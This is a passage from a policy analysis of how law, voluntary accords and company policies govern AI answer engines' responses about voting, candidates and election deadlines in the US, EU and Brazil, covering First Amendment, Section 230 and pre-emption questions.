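| A general chatbot that gives only neutral facts about voting, parties and candidates | Not high-risk |
| A general chatbot with no safeguard against voting advice | Apparently high-risk, but the draft is unclear |

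The last row matters most for ChatGPT and its rivals. The draft exempts general-purpose systems only if they have "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections. EPD infers that a chatbot without them could count as a voting aid, but complains that the drafting obscures this. It wants the Commission to specify which safeguards are sufficient.

Inferring intent from a missing safeguard fits poorly with the Act, because a missing safeguard is usually evidence of carelessness, and a careless provider doesn't necessarily intend to influence anyone. The Commission could reply that a company that knows people use its chatbot to choose a party, and lets it answer, has accepted that use. That argument would be strong against a company whose own tests showed frequent recommendations, but weak against one whose safeguards fail only occasionally.

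If the Commission keeps this approach, providers will have a good reason to make their chatbots refuse voting advice, because refusing costs much less than complying with the high-risk rules. The AI Act would have an effect similar to Brazil's ban, except that a company could still choose to offer voting advice and accept the extra duties.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were originally due in August 2026, but for standalone systems they now start in December 2027, after the French presidential election in spring 2027. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

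### Whether a neutral comparison should be lawful

If a Brazilian asks an answer engine how Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro differ on crime, and the engine only summarises both programmes, it has not ranked or recommended anyone. But paragraph 1-C also bans indirect favouritism, and a rival campaign could easily argue that the summary's wording favours one candidate.

One argument for allowing the answer is that voters want the information. Most of the Americans in Pew's survey who used chatbots for election information were looking for candidates' positions. Few people will read several official programmes in full, and those with the least time lose the most if an engine refuses to summarise the programmes. They may turn to campaign videos or to friends who already agree with them. Luettgau's British trials suggest that such summaries can be useful. Summaries also serve the Brazilian court's aim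 of protecting voters' own decisions, because voters who understand both programmes are better able to decide for themselves.

The case against comparisons is that none is completely neutral. Someone has to choose the topics, and a comparison that covers only crime helps whichever candidate looks toughest on it. The engine also chooses which promises to include and how much space to give each. Its sources may be poor. For example, Meta AI answered a question about the best governor of Bahia partly with slogans from supporters on social media. Newspapers make similar choices, but they do so in public, where rivals can object.

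Users who have read a fair comparison will also often ask, "Which of them suits me better?" Taylor had to ask only one sharper question before Claude gave a name. A provider that allows comparisons has to train its model to stop at that point even when users repeatedly try to get past it, which is harder to enforce than refusing the whole subject.

These objections are a better case for setting conditions on comparisons than for banning them. An engine could cover every registered candidate, or the ones the user names, and ask the same questions about each. It could quote the programmes that candidates file with the court, list the candidates in ballot or random order, and leave out scores and verdicts. A regulator could test for bias by swapping the names attached to two programmes and checking whether the tone changes. Some bias would remain, but probably less than in most of the other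 sources voters would use.

Matching a voter to a candidate is different, even if the voter chooses all the criteria. Both StemWijzer and an answer engine arguably apply only the voter's own priorities, but StemWijzer uses the same statements for everyone, and outsiders can check how it gets from answers to parties. A general chatbot works out each match afresh, and the Dutch test suggests that it can err in a consistent direction. Allowing matching in dedicated tools with a published method, as the EU's draft would, seems better than Brazil's complete ban. It is reasonable to keep matching out of general chatbots until they pass a test like the Dutch one.

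Brazil's court could clarify much of this without amending the resolution by ruling that comparing official programmes is not ranking when the comparison treats every candidate alike. Until then, a cautious company has little reason to offer such comparisons, and a block as wide as Gemini's will remain the safest way to comply.

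## Voluntary accords and company election policies

Outside Brazil, the law rarely specifies whether an answer engine may recommend a candidate or which source it must use for voter registration deadlines, so providers usually decide. Companies have described their choices in a joint 2024 accord and in their own election policies, none of which is binding in itself.

### What the Munich accord covers

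In January 2024, a fake recording of President Biden's voice discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's primary, according to OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024). On February 16, twenty technology companies signed an accord on AI and elections at the Munich Security Conference, Bruegel's *Tech firms’ promise to fight election fakes is a good start* reports. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* now lists 27 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. X also signed, but Perplexity and Grok's developer, xAI, did not.

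*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024) defines deceptive content as "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that misrepresent candidates, officials or other important figures, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. The definition does not include text, so the accord did not cover a chatbot that typed the wrong registration deadline.

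The accord would arguably have covered a chatbot that spoke the same wrong deadline aloud, since the answer would be AI-generated audio with false voting information. But the signatories were concerned with "intentional and undisclosed" deception, which doesn't describe an unintentional error by a service that everyone knows to be AI. The accord also excludes models meant mainly for business customers, which could leave out a chatbot on a county's website if it was built on one of them.

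The table lists the eight commitments and what each might have required if the accord had covered written answers.

| Commitment | Possible meaning for written answers |
|---|---|
| Develop technology to identify AI media or certify real media | Little, since readers already know a chatbot is AI |
| Assess models for the risk of deceptive election content | Test how often the engine gives wrong deadlines |
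| Try to detect such content on public platforms | Little, since most answers are private |
| Respond appropriately to content they detect | Correct known errors |
| Share good practice and tools with other companies | Warn competitors about a misleading web page |
| Tell the public how they handle such content | Publish election policies and perhaps error rates |
| Consult outside experts and civil society | Ask election officials which rules engines get wrong |
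| Support public education | Teach voters to check a date before relying on it |

Even for fake videos, the commitments are loosely worded. Companies promised to work "toward" attaching machine-readable marks and to "seek" to detect deceptive content, but they set no deadline or minimum result. The commitments applied only "through 2024".

### Whether the signatories kept their word

The fullest review is *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. It uses three sets of company reports: replies to a May 2024 letter from Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee; updates for the accord's website that September; and answers to the center's own questions that December.

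About 85% of the 27 companies gave Senator Warner some information, but only 12 answered the Brennan Center, and fewer than half sent an update for the website. The companies may have grown tired of reporting, but they probably also took a powerful senator more seriously than a nonprofit.

On average, the companies' reports discussed 66.4% of the eight commitments. This figure does not measure how many commitments the companies kept. Google gave Warner specifics, such as a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X replied that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures.

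In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center rated how well each company had met each commitment, using the best of that company's reports. The center took the companies at their word, so the ratings are generous, and a company with good lawyers and a large communications team could do well without having changed much. The accord gave outsiders no way to audit the signatories and no common measures for comparing them. The center recommends that signatories of future accords pay into a shared fund for independent audits.

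### The search for a successor

No new accord appears to have replaced the Munich one before the 2026 midterms. In March, Warner (2026) still counted it among the "only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media, though he called such voluntary efforts imperfect. He wrote to 17 companies, including xAI but not Perplexity (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The measures he requested, such as watermarks and channels for reporting impersonation, again targeted fake media and would not have addressed wrong written answers.

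In June, 24 civil society groups asked companies to commit or recommit to the accord for future elections. Their letter, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), goes further than the accord because it covers chatbots. The groups want chatbots to stop answering questions about registration and about when, where and how to vote, and to send users to election offices or trusted nonpartisan services instead. They also want companies to publish reports before and after the election, with figures on the election problems they found and how many users asked for voting information. The user counts would help show how many voters depend on answer engines, which outsiders must now estimate from surveys.

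In a letter a month earlier, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, had asked seven companies whether they had audited their models' answers about federal candidates and would publish the results before November, MeriTalk reports. They also wanted a procedure for campaigns and elected officials to get factual errors corrected. The companies had 30 days to reply in writing but faced no penalty for not doing so.

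### What companies said they would do in 2026

The table compares the public election policies of seven companies. The entries for Microsoft, xAI and Perplexity rely on Bernard's June review, and those companies may have said more since then.

| Company | Voting information | Candidates and campaigns | Published tests of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Democracy Works data with official links; vote counts from the Associated Press (AP) | No political ads or mass campaign messages; answers objective by default | Political bias |
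| Google | Data from governments and Democracy Works; AP vote counts | Rules for political ads; nothing on bias in AI answers | None in its election statement |
| Anthropic | Banner linking to TurboVote; web search | Equal treatment of political views; no deceptive campaigns | Bias, misuse and how often Claude searches the web |
| Microsoft | No update for 2026 | No update for 2026 | None for 2026 |
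| Meta | Notices on Facebook and Instagram; nothing on Meta AI | Rules for political ads | None for Meta AI |
| xAI | No clear policy | No clear policy | None |
| Perplexity | Its 2024 election hub is inactive | Users may not run political campaigns with it | None |

Google has changed its approach the most. In late 2023, Google announced that it would restrict Gemini's answers to election questions, and it later extended the restriction to AI Overviews and other products. In September 2026, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced tools showing polling places, registration deadlines and live results across Search, including AI Mode and AI Overviews, and in the Gemini app. The change seems inconsistent with Google's block on Gemini's election answers in Brazil, which the company described as a global measure. Google may be applying different rules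 in different countries, or allowing answers only where it has an official data source.

The data covers only elections in communities of more than 5,000 people, according to Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), so a voter in a small town may find nothing about a local race. Google also hasn't promised that its AI will base every election answer on this data, so a box showing the right polling place could appear beside a paragraph that gives the wrong hours.

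The companies' move towards answering goes against what the civil society groups asked for. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) defends direct answers on the grounds that every extra click loses some voters. Democracy Works has an interest because it supplies the data, but its argument is sound as long as the engine uses that data. The groups' request makes more sense for engines with no such source, which, judging by Meta's public statements, include Meta AI.

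OpenAI's formal policy bans any use for political campaigning, Bernard notes, but its election statement allows campaigns to use ChatGPT for planning, translation and everyday writing. In effect, the statement bans producing or distributing campaign messages "at scale", though OpenAI doesn't say how many messages that is. Presumably a volunteer could ask for one letter to a neighbour, but a campaign couldn't generate 50,000 personalised letters.

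Meta's silence about its chatbot is the most striking gap, given how many people use its apps. Its elections page describes registration notices at the top of Facebook and Instagram feeds and a searchable library of political ads, but not how Meta AI should answer a voter. In August, 19 House Democrats complained that Meta's 2026 policies were mostly about paid advertising, but none of the nine questions in their letter concerns Meta AI's answers (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026).

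### What tests of even-handedness measure

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models for political bias. Anthropic gives Claude pairs of requests for the same task from opposing political positions, such as an essay for a tax cut and an essay against it. A grading model compares the two replies. Claude would score poorly if it wrote several careful paragraphs for one side and a single sentence for the other. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It has published the method and the prompts, so others can repeat the test.

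OpenAI's test checks for several faults, including one-sided coverage and political opinions that the model presents as its own. That should make it better at catching recommendations than a test based only on matched pairs, which could miss an engine that recommends a candidate from each voter's own side. A matched-pair test would also miss favouritism within one side, such as Claude's advice to Taylor to vote for Karen Bass over Nithya Raman, both Democrats.

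Both companies count some refusals to discuss politics against a model. This is a reasonable way to measure usefulness, and it can also reveal a model that argues for one side but refuses to argue for the other. But it rewards a model for engaging with questions that Brazil wants it to handle with great restraint. To do well on its own test and comply with the Brazilian ban, a provider has to train its model to discuss candidates at length without ever preferring one.

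Anthropic also ran 600 prompts to test whether Claude follows its election rules. Half were harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and half were legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or with about one failure. Both models did worse in simulated conversations where someone tried to build an influence operation step by step. One responded appropriately 90% of the time and the other 94%.

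These tests cover misuse of Claude and the bias scores cover balance, but neither measures how often a voter gets the wrong deadline. The 2026 election statements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI give no error rate for voting answers, although each company could measure its own more cheaply than any outside researcher. A company has good reasons to publish its balance score but not its error rate, since a high error rate would be embarrassing and a future plaintiff could quote it.

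### How American law can enforce a promise

The Federal Trade Commission can use its power over deceptive practices against companies that break their public promises. In 2012, Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The commission also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code. Google did not have to follow the code, but it could not tell users that it did unless that was true.

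The same reasoning could apply to election promises, if they are specific enough. OpenAI said on October 20 that its Democracy Works integration was live in the United States "across languages". An investigator could test that in an afternoon by asking for registration deadlines in Spanish and Vietnamese. Anthropic's promise to show a banner on questions about registration is as easy to check. But the Munich accord required companies to be "seeking" to detect deceptive content, and it would be very hard to prove that a company had not been doing so.

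The commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to users' choices. That is plausible for someone who picked ChatGPT because it advertised official voting data, but less so for someone who didn't know about the partnership. The penalty for a first offence is often only an order to stop. Google had to pay in 2012 because it was already under such an order.

The larger problem is that this kind of enforcement penalizes companies for making promises. Anthropic could get into trouble if its banner stopped appearing, while xAI has made no clear promise that it could break. A cautious lawyer would advise a company to keep its election policy short and vague. Unless a law requires every provider to publish a policy with certain contents, stricter enforcement of voluntary policies may leave voters with fewer promises.

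### The European code on disinformation

The EU has attached a voluntary code to a binding law. Online platforms and advertisers agreed on a code of practice against disinformation in 2018, and a larger group rewrote it in 2022. In February 2025, the European Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), with effect from July 1, 2025.

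Companies can still choose whether to sign the code and which commitments to accept, but the yearly audit of a very large platform or search engine must now cover the commitments it has accepted. Breaking a commitment isn't automatically a breach of the DSA, though it gives the Commission evidence that the company's measures against systemic risks are too weak. According to the DSA's recitals, the Commission may also count it against a company if it refuses an invitation to join such a code without a proper explanation.

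Some companies reduced their commitments before the change. Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023. In January 2025, weeks before the endorsement, Google told the Commission that it would not take on the code's fact-checking commitments for Search and YouTube. This was foreseeable, since audits make commitments more burdensome. As a result, the firmer code required less of some of its most important members.

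The code would do little about answer engines even if every provider signed, because it mainly covers people who spread false content on purpose and companies that profit from it. When an answer engine gives a wrong registration deadline, it is usually an accident. *The European Democracy Shield* (Quaritsch, 2025) lists better labelling of AI content among the topics the Commission wants to explore with signatories, but labels wouldn't tell voters which date is right.

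Quaritsch also argues that soft measures can help when people break rules involuntarily, but are unlikely to work when they do so deliberately. The argument is about political parties and governments, but it suggests that voluntary commitments could suit answer engines better than they suit propagandists, because no provider wants its engine to give the wrong deadline. A provider may still deliberately decide, however, that fixing the error in a small country's language isn't worth the money.

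### Contracts

A contract can bind a company without any new law. OpenAI has licensed AP's vote counts through the 2028 US elections, according to *OpenAI Partners with AP, Targets Cyber Threats in Major Election Integrity Push*. That makes the feed more durable than a statement on a website, which OpenAI could delete at any time. But a data licence usually protects the supplier. It doesn't necessarily require OpenAI to show the data to every voter who asks, and a voter who got a wrong answer normally couldn't sue under it.

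An election authority could negotiate a more useful agreement by offering the company a direct feed of deadlines and polling places. In return, the company could promise to use the feed for every question it covers, correct reported errors within a day and give officials a way to test the engine. The contract could also set a fixed payment for each error the company fails to correct on time, because the harm from a lost vote is hard to value in money. Brazil's electoral court has signed cooperation agreements with social media companies since 2022, though these have relied more on goodwill than on penalties.

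Election offices would have limited bargaining power because the United States has about 10,000 election jurisdictions, and most of what they would offer is already public. A group of states acting together would have more, particularly if they also buy AI services for their own staff, since they could then make the election terms a condition of the purchase.

### Speed against staying power

The best argument for voluntary measures is that companies can adopt them quickly. The Munich signatories reached their agreement before most of 2024's elections. The Commission took until August 2026 to designate ChatGPT under the DSA, and OpenAI's duties don't begin until January 2027. Companies can also copy each other without waiting for a legislature. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all used Democracy Works in 2026, although no American law required it.

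The argument against voluntary measures is that companies can drop them as quickly as they adopt them. Perplexity let its election hub lapse before the midterms, although it had drawn nearly four million page views in two days in 2024, according to Democracy Works. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, less than four years after Mark Zuckerberg praised it to Congress as "industry-leading".

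Some companies have continued to develop their voluntary election measures since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic published more detailed plans for 2026, and Google, which had withheld AI answers about elections, began providing them using official data. Their products had become a common way to look things up, so mistakes could do more damage to their reputations. Microsoft, Meta and xAI said the least, which suggests that the strength of a company's promise depends on how much it expects to gain from making it.

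Companies also give some places more attention than others. OpenAI's live vote counts cover the United States and Brazil, and Anthropic planned election banners for the same two countries, with others to follow later. Voters in a smaller country's election or an American school board race get much less, and few journalists would notice a wrong answer about those elections.

A modest law could make voluntary measures somewhat less fragile while keeping their speed. It could require each large provider to publish its election policy by a fixed date, include in it an error rate for voting answers in each official language, and keep the promised safeguards running until officials certify the result. The civil society groups suggested a similar period for social media platforms, starting 90 days before the election, which in many states is well before registration closes. Providers could still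 choose their own methods, but they couldn't avoid scrutiny by promising nothing or switch off a safeguard in the middle of a campaign.

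## Free speech, immunity and federal limits on American state laws

An American state that wanted to turn these voluntary promises into law would face three obstacles. The First Amendment limits what a government can forbid or force people to say. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, shields online services from liability for other people's content. Federal law can also override, or "pre-empt", state law, and the Trump administration wants it to override much of the states' regulation of AI.

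No court appears to have ruled on a state law about answer engines' responses to voters, so predictions have to be based on cases about deepfakes, companion chatbots and advertisements.

### The First Amendment tests

A law that restricts speech because of its subject normally has to pass strict scrutiny, a test that most such laws fail. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is the least restrictive way to serve it.

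False statements don't lose First Amendment protection just because they are false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals. The justices in the majority disagreed about the test, but all left room for laws against falsehoods that cause a specific harm, such as fraud and defamation. A wrong deadline that keeps someone from voting seems to cause that kind of harm.

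The court came closer to the subject in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), which struck down a ban on political clothing at polling places. The court wrote in a footnote that it did not doubt that a state may prohibit "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". The remark helps states, but it wasn't needed to decide the case, so it doesn't bind other courts. It also covers only messages intended to mislead, and an answer engine's mistakes are almost always accidental.

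Appeals courts have rarely ruled on whether free speech protections cover even deliberate lies about voting procedure. In 2023 a jury convicted Douglass Mackey, who had posted fake advertisements telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. The trial judge had rejected his free speech defence. In 2025 an appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had not proved a conspiracy, so it did not decide the free speech question.

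Laws that force people to say something usually face strict scrutiny too. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertising, set a looser test for some business disclosures. A state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome.

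It isn't clear that this looser test covers an engine's answers. Charging for ChatGPT doesn't by itself make its answers commercial speech, since newspapers also charge readers and their articles get full protection. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that even a pure transparency law faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech.

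### The rulings on California's deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice. California Governor Gavin Newsom condemned it and, on September 17, signed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2839 restricted the people who distribute them, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label them. Kohls sued within minutes, and federal judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 on October 2, five weeks before the presidential election.

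In August 2025 Mendez ruled against both laws. He struck down AB 2655 first, under Section 230. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that decision before he released his full reasons. He ruled on AB 2839 on August 29 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. The AB 2839 ruling is more useful for predicting what would happen to a law on AI answers.

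Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. The law failed because it went much further than necessary. It punished deceptive content likely to harm a candidate but not content likely to help one, which is viewpoint discrimination. It also let almost anyone who received the content sue. Its standards were too vague, because whether a video harms a candidate's "electoral prospects" depends on who is watching. At the hearing, the state's own lawyer would not take a position on whether the law covered the Harris parody.

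California argued that satirists could add a disclaimer. Mendez answered that the required text would often fill the whole screen and that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

The judge also thought the state had ignored milder remedies, such as fact-checking. The plaintiffs' expert had cited Grok as a fact-checking tool that already worked at scale. But in 2024 Grok gave voters the wrong ballot deadlines for nine states. This part of the reasoning therefore looks weak for a law about answer engines, because they can hardly be relied on to correct their own errors.

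More helpfully for states, Mendez suggested that California could have limited the law to demonstrably false facts, "like the time, date, place, or manner of voting". Such a law would cover a wrong registration deadline. But when the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California first blocked AB 2839, California was defending it as a restriction on *knowing* falsehoods, so the suggestion doesn't establish that a state could punish an innocent mistake.

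The August order protects only the plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025, and both sides filed briefs in January and March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers. The questions listed in X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) concern only AB 2655. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

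### Minnesota's law is still in force

Minnesota's 2023 ban on election deepfakes remains in force, but no appeals court has decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, asked for an order blocking it. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld a lower court's refusal to grant one, as MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026) reports. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask, which undercut the claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

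In X's separate challenge, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, the court paused the constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over but let the Section 230 claim go ahead, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025) reports that X lost the Section 230 claim in December 2025 because it had not shown that the law could harm it. According to FindLaw, the law is aimed at people who spread deepfakes, and the judge thought X itself was unlikely to do so with the recklessness the law requires. The court does not appear to have ruled on the constitutional claims since.

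A newer Minnesota case had the same result. In May 2026 the state banned AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect. The judge refused to block the ban, partly reasoning that a company that feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

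These rulings show that the timing of a lawsuit matters. Kohls sued California on the day the governor signed its laws and had one of them blocked before the election. If a state passes an answer-engine law in the summer of an election year and a provider sues at once, a court could easily block the law by October. If providers wait, the law may stay in force for years without a court deciding whether it is valid.

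### Whether an engine's answer is speech

All of this depends on whether the First Amendment protects what a language model writes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the claim, but the judge said she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output is speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free speech group FIRE.

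The judge refused to dismiss the case at an early stage but did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected. She let claims about defective design and missing warnings proceed, as if the chatbot were a product. She also accepted that the company could rely on its *users'* First Amendment rights, as *The Listener's First Amendment* points out. The case settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her rulings.

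The company had compared its chatbot to a video game, which the First Amendment protects. People speak through the characters in a game, but the judge was not convinced that anyone speaks through a chatbot in the same way, according to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment*. The mother's lawyers argued that there is no speech without a human speaker, and they also cited a 1983 case about Blackie, a "talking" cat whose owners had claimed free speech rights on its behalf. The company called the comparison to the cat case misplaced, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

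FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that the judge viewed speech too narrowly. It also objected to her reliance on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which raised the possibility that some AI decisions express no human view. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) agrees that the First Amendment should apply, even in tragic cases.

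Courts will probably protect political answers eventually, and the best reason is the voter's right to receive them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by mail from abroad, without asking whether the foreign senders had any rights. A voter who wants an engine's comparison of two candidates has at least as good a claim. The defamation cases also support protection. The judge in Walters's case against OpenAI applied the actual malice rule, which exists to protect free speech and would make little sense if the output weren't speech.

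Few judges are likely to want a ruling the other way, because it would let legislators regulate AI answers, including those that criticise the legislators themselves, almost as they regulate household products.

### Section 230 and answers that the provider wrote

Section 230 was meant to let websites host and moderate other people's posts without facing a lawsuit over each one. As quoted by Reason, it bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". State laws that conflict with this rule have no effect. But a company is itself an information content provider if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

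California's AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million Californian users to remove or label certain deepfakes, and to respond to users' complaints within 36 hours. Section 230 bars treating platforms as the publishers of users' posts, but California argued that AB 2655 did not do so because it left platforms no editorial choice. X Corp. replied that Section 230 forbids taking that choice away, and Judge Mendez agreed. The case concerned posts written by users, however, whereas a chatbot's sentences come from the provider's own software.

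That difference is the main reason to think Section 230 doesn't cover a written answer. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section, takes this view, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Character Technologies did not use Section 230 as a defence in the *Garcia* case. A lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025) saw this as a sign that AI companies doubt the defence would work.

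Providers can argue that their models only "remix" what others have written. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail when the false claim did not exist before the chatbot produced it. It adds, citing the law professor Eugene Volokh, that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has heard or read before.

The argument for immunity is better for summaries and quotations. Courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Suppose a county website wrongly gives October 20 as the registration deadline. If an engine quotes that line and links to it, the county made the error and the provider has a good defence. A faithful paraphrase is harder to classify, since the engine chose the words but not the date. If the website correctly gave October 20 for the 2024 election and the engine presents it as the 2026 deadline,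 the engine has created the falsehood.

The few decisions so far concern AI features on social networks. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), where a platform that used AI to moderate posts kept its Section 230 protection, with two cases in which Meta's AI had allegedly helped to write advertisements. In one of these, *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence to claims about fraudulent stock promotions. The plaintiffs still lost a few months later because federal securities law blocked their claims (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

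Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230's shield at the start of such cases. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the Ninth Circuit has also held, in a social media addiction case, that Section 230 is a defence to liability rather than an immunity from being sued. That makes the shield less valuable, because a company may have to pay for much of a lawsuit before it benefits.

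Providers that combine the two defences have to argue that an answer is their own expression, to claim First Amendment protection, and also that it is somebody else's information, to claim Section 230 immunity. Crowell & Moring warn that a company could end up with neither protection.

### Federal pre-emption

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can pre-empt state laws expressly. Courts can also find a state law pre-empted because nobody could obey both it and federal law, or because it obstructs Congress's purpose. The power to pre-empt must come from Congress, which can delegate it to an agency, so a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

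Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, therefore works indirectly. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how existing law pre-empts state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

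The FTC's proposal, published on July 1, 2026, relies on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC reasons that consumers expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company that secretly steers its answers towards some other goal may be deceiving them, even if a state law requires it to. The FTC (2026) concludes that such a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", and gives Colorado's AI law as its example.

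There are good reasons to doubt this. A company could obey both laws by disclosing what the state requires, since it would then deceive no one. The proposal is also guidance, not a rule, as Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* points out, so it has little force in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, agreed and added that the FTC would itself breach the First Amendment by deciding which AI answers are accurate enough. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed.

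Legal pressure may lead states to weaken their laws even without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and in May 2026, before a judge had decided the case, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices.

Congress has not passed a general pre-emption law, though Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have suspended some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft targeted laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026).

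The FRONTIER Act, from the same two members, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in just three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for companies that deploy AI, or states' terms for buying AI. On November 19 Trahan proposed weakening the pre-emption further by allowing any state law more protective than the federal one.

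Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so a broad ban on state AI laws is unlikely to pass soon. A federal law that protects strong state rules isn't certain either, because any bill still needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Even the narrow version of the FRONTIER Act could affect elections. A state law requiring providers to publish their error rates for voting answers might count as risk transparency. The big providers both develop and deploy their models, so they would probably argue with the states over which role the law regulated.

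### Four possible state laws

The table shows how the three obstacles apply to four laws a state might pass. The ban on false deadlines appears twice because its chances depend on when the provider becomes liable.

| State law | First Amendment | Section 230 | Federal pre-emption as of December 2026 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false deadlines, with liability for the first error | Probably fails | May protect quotations of a wrong page | Low risk | Struck down |
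| No false deadlines, with liability only after an official warning | Probably passes | Same | Low risk | Survives |
| Mandatory link to the election office | Uncertain | Little obstacle | Low risk | Survives, but only narrowly |
| Mandatory AI label | Probably passes if the label is small | Little obstacle | Low risk | Survives |
| No candidate recommendations | Almost certainly fails | Little obstacle | Most exposed to the FTC's theory | Struck down |

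A law that fined a provider for every wrong election deadline would punish honest mistakes. It would also push engines to refuse election questions, which would suppress many correct answers. Courts dislike laws with that effect, particularly when a correction would be enough.

The 48-hour correction duty suggested earlier is much safer, because it applies only once officials have told the provider of a specific error. To stay within Mendez's suggestion, the law should cover only checkable facts such as dates and places, and only public officials should be able to enforce it. It should also let the provider contest the notice, because election officials make mistakes. The main doubt comes from the word "intended" in *Mansky*, since a provider that is slow to fix an error may not intend to mislead anyone. Neither version is at risk under the FTC's theory, because neither requires an engine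 to alter a truthful answer.

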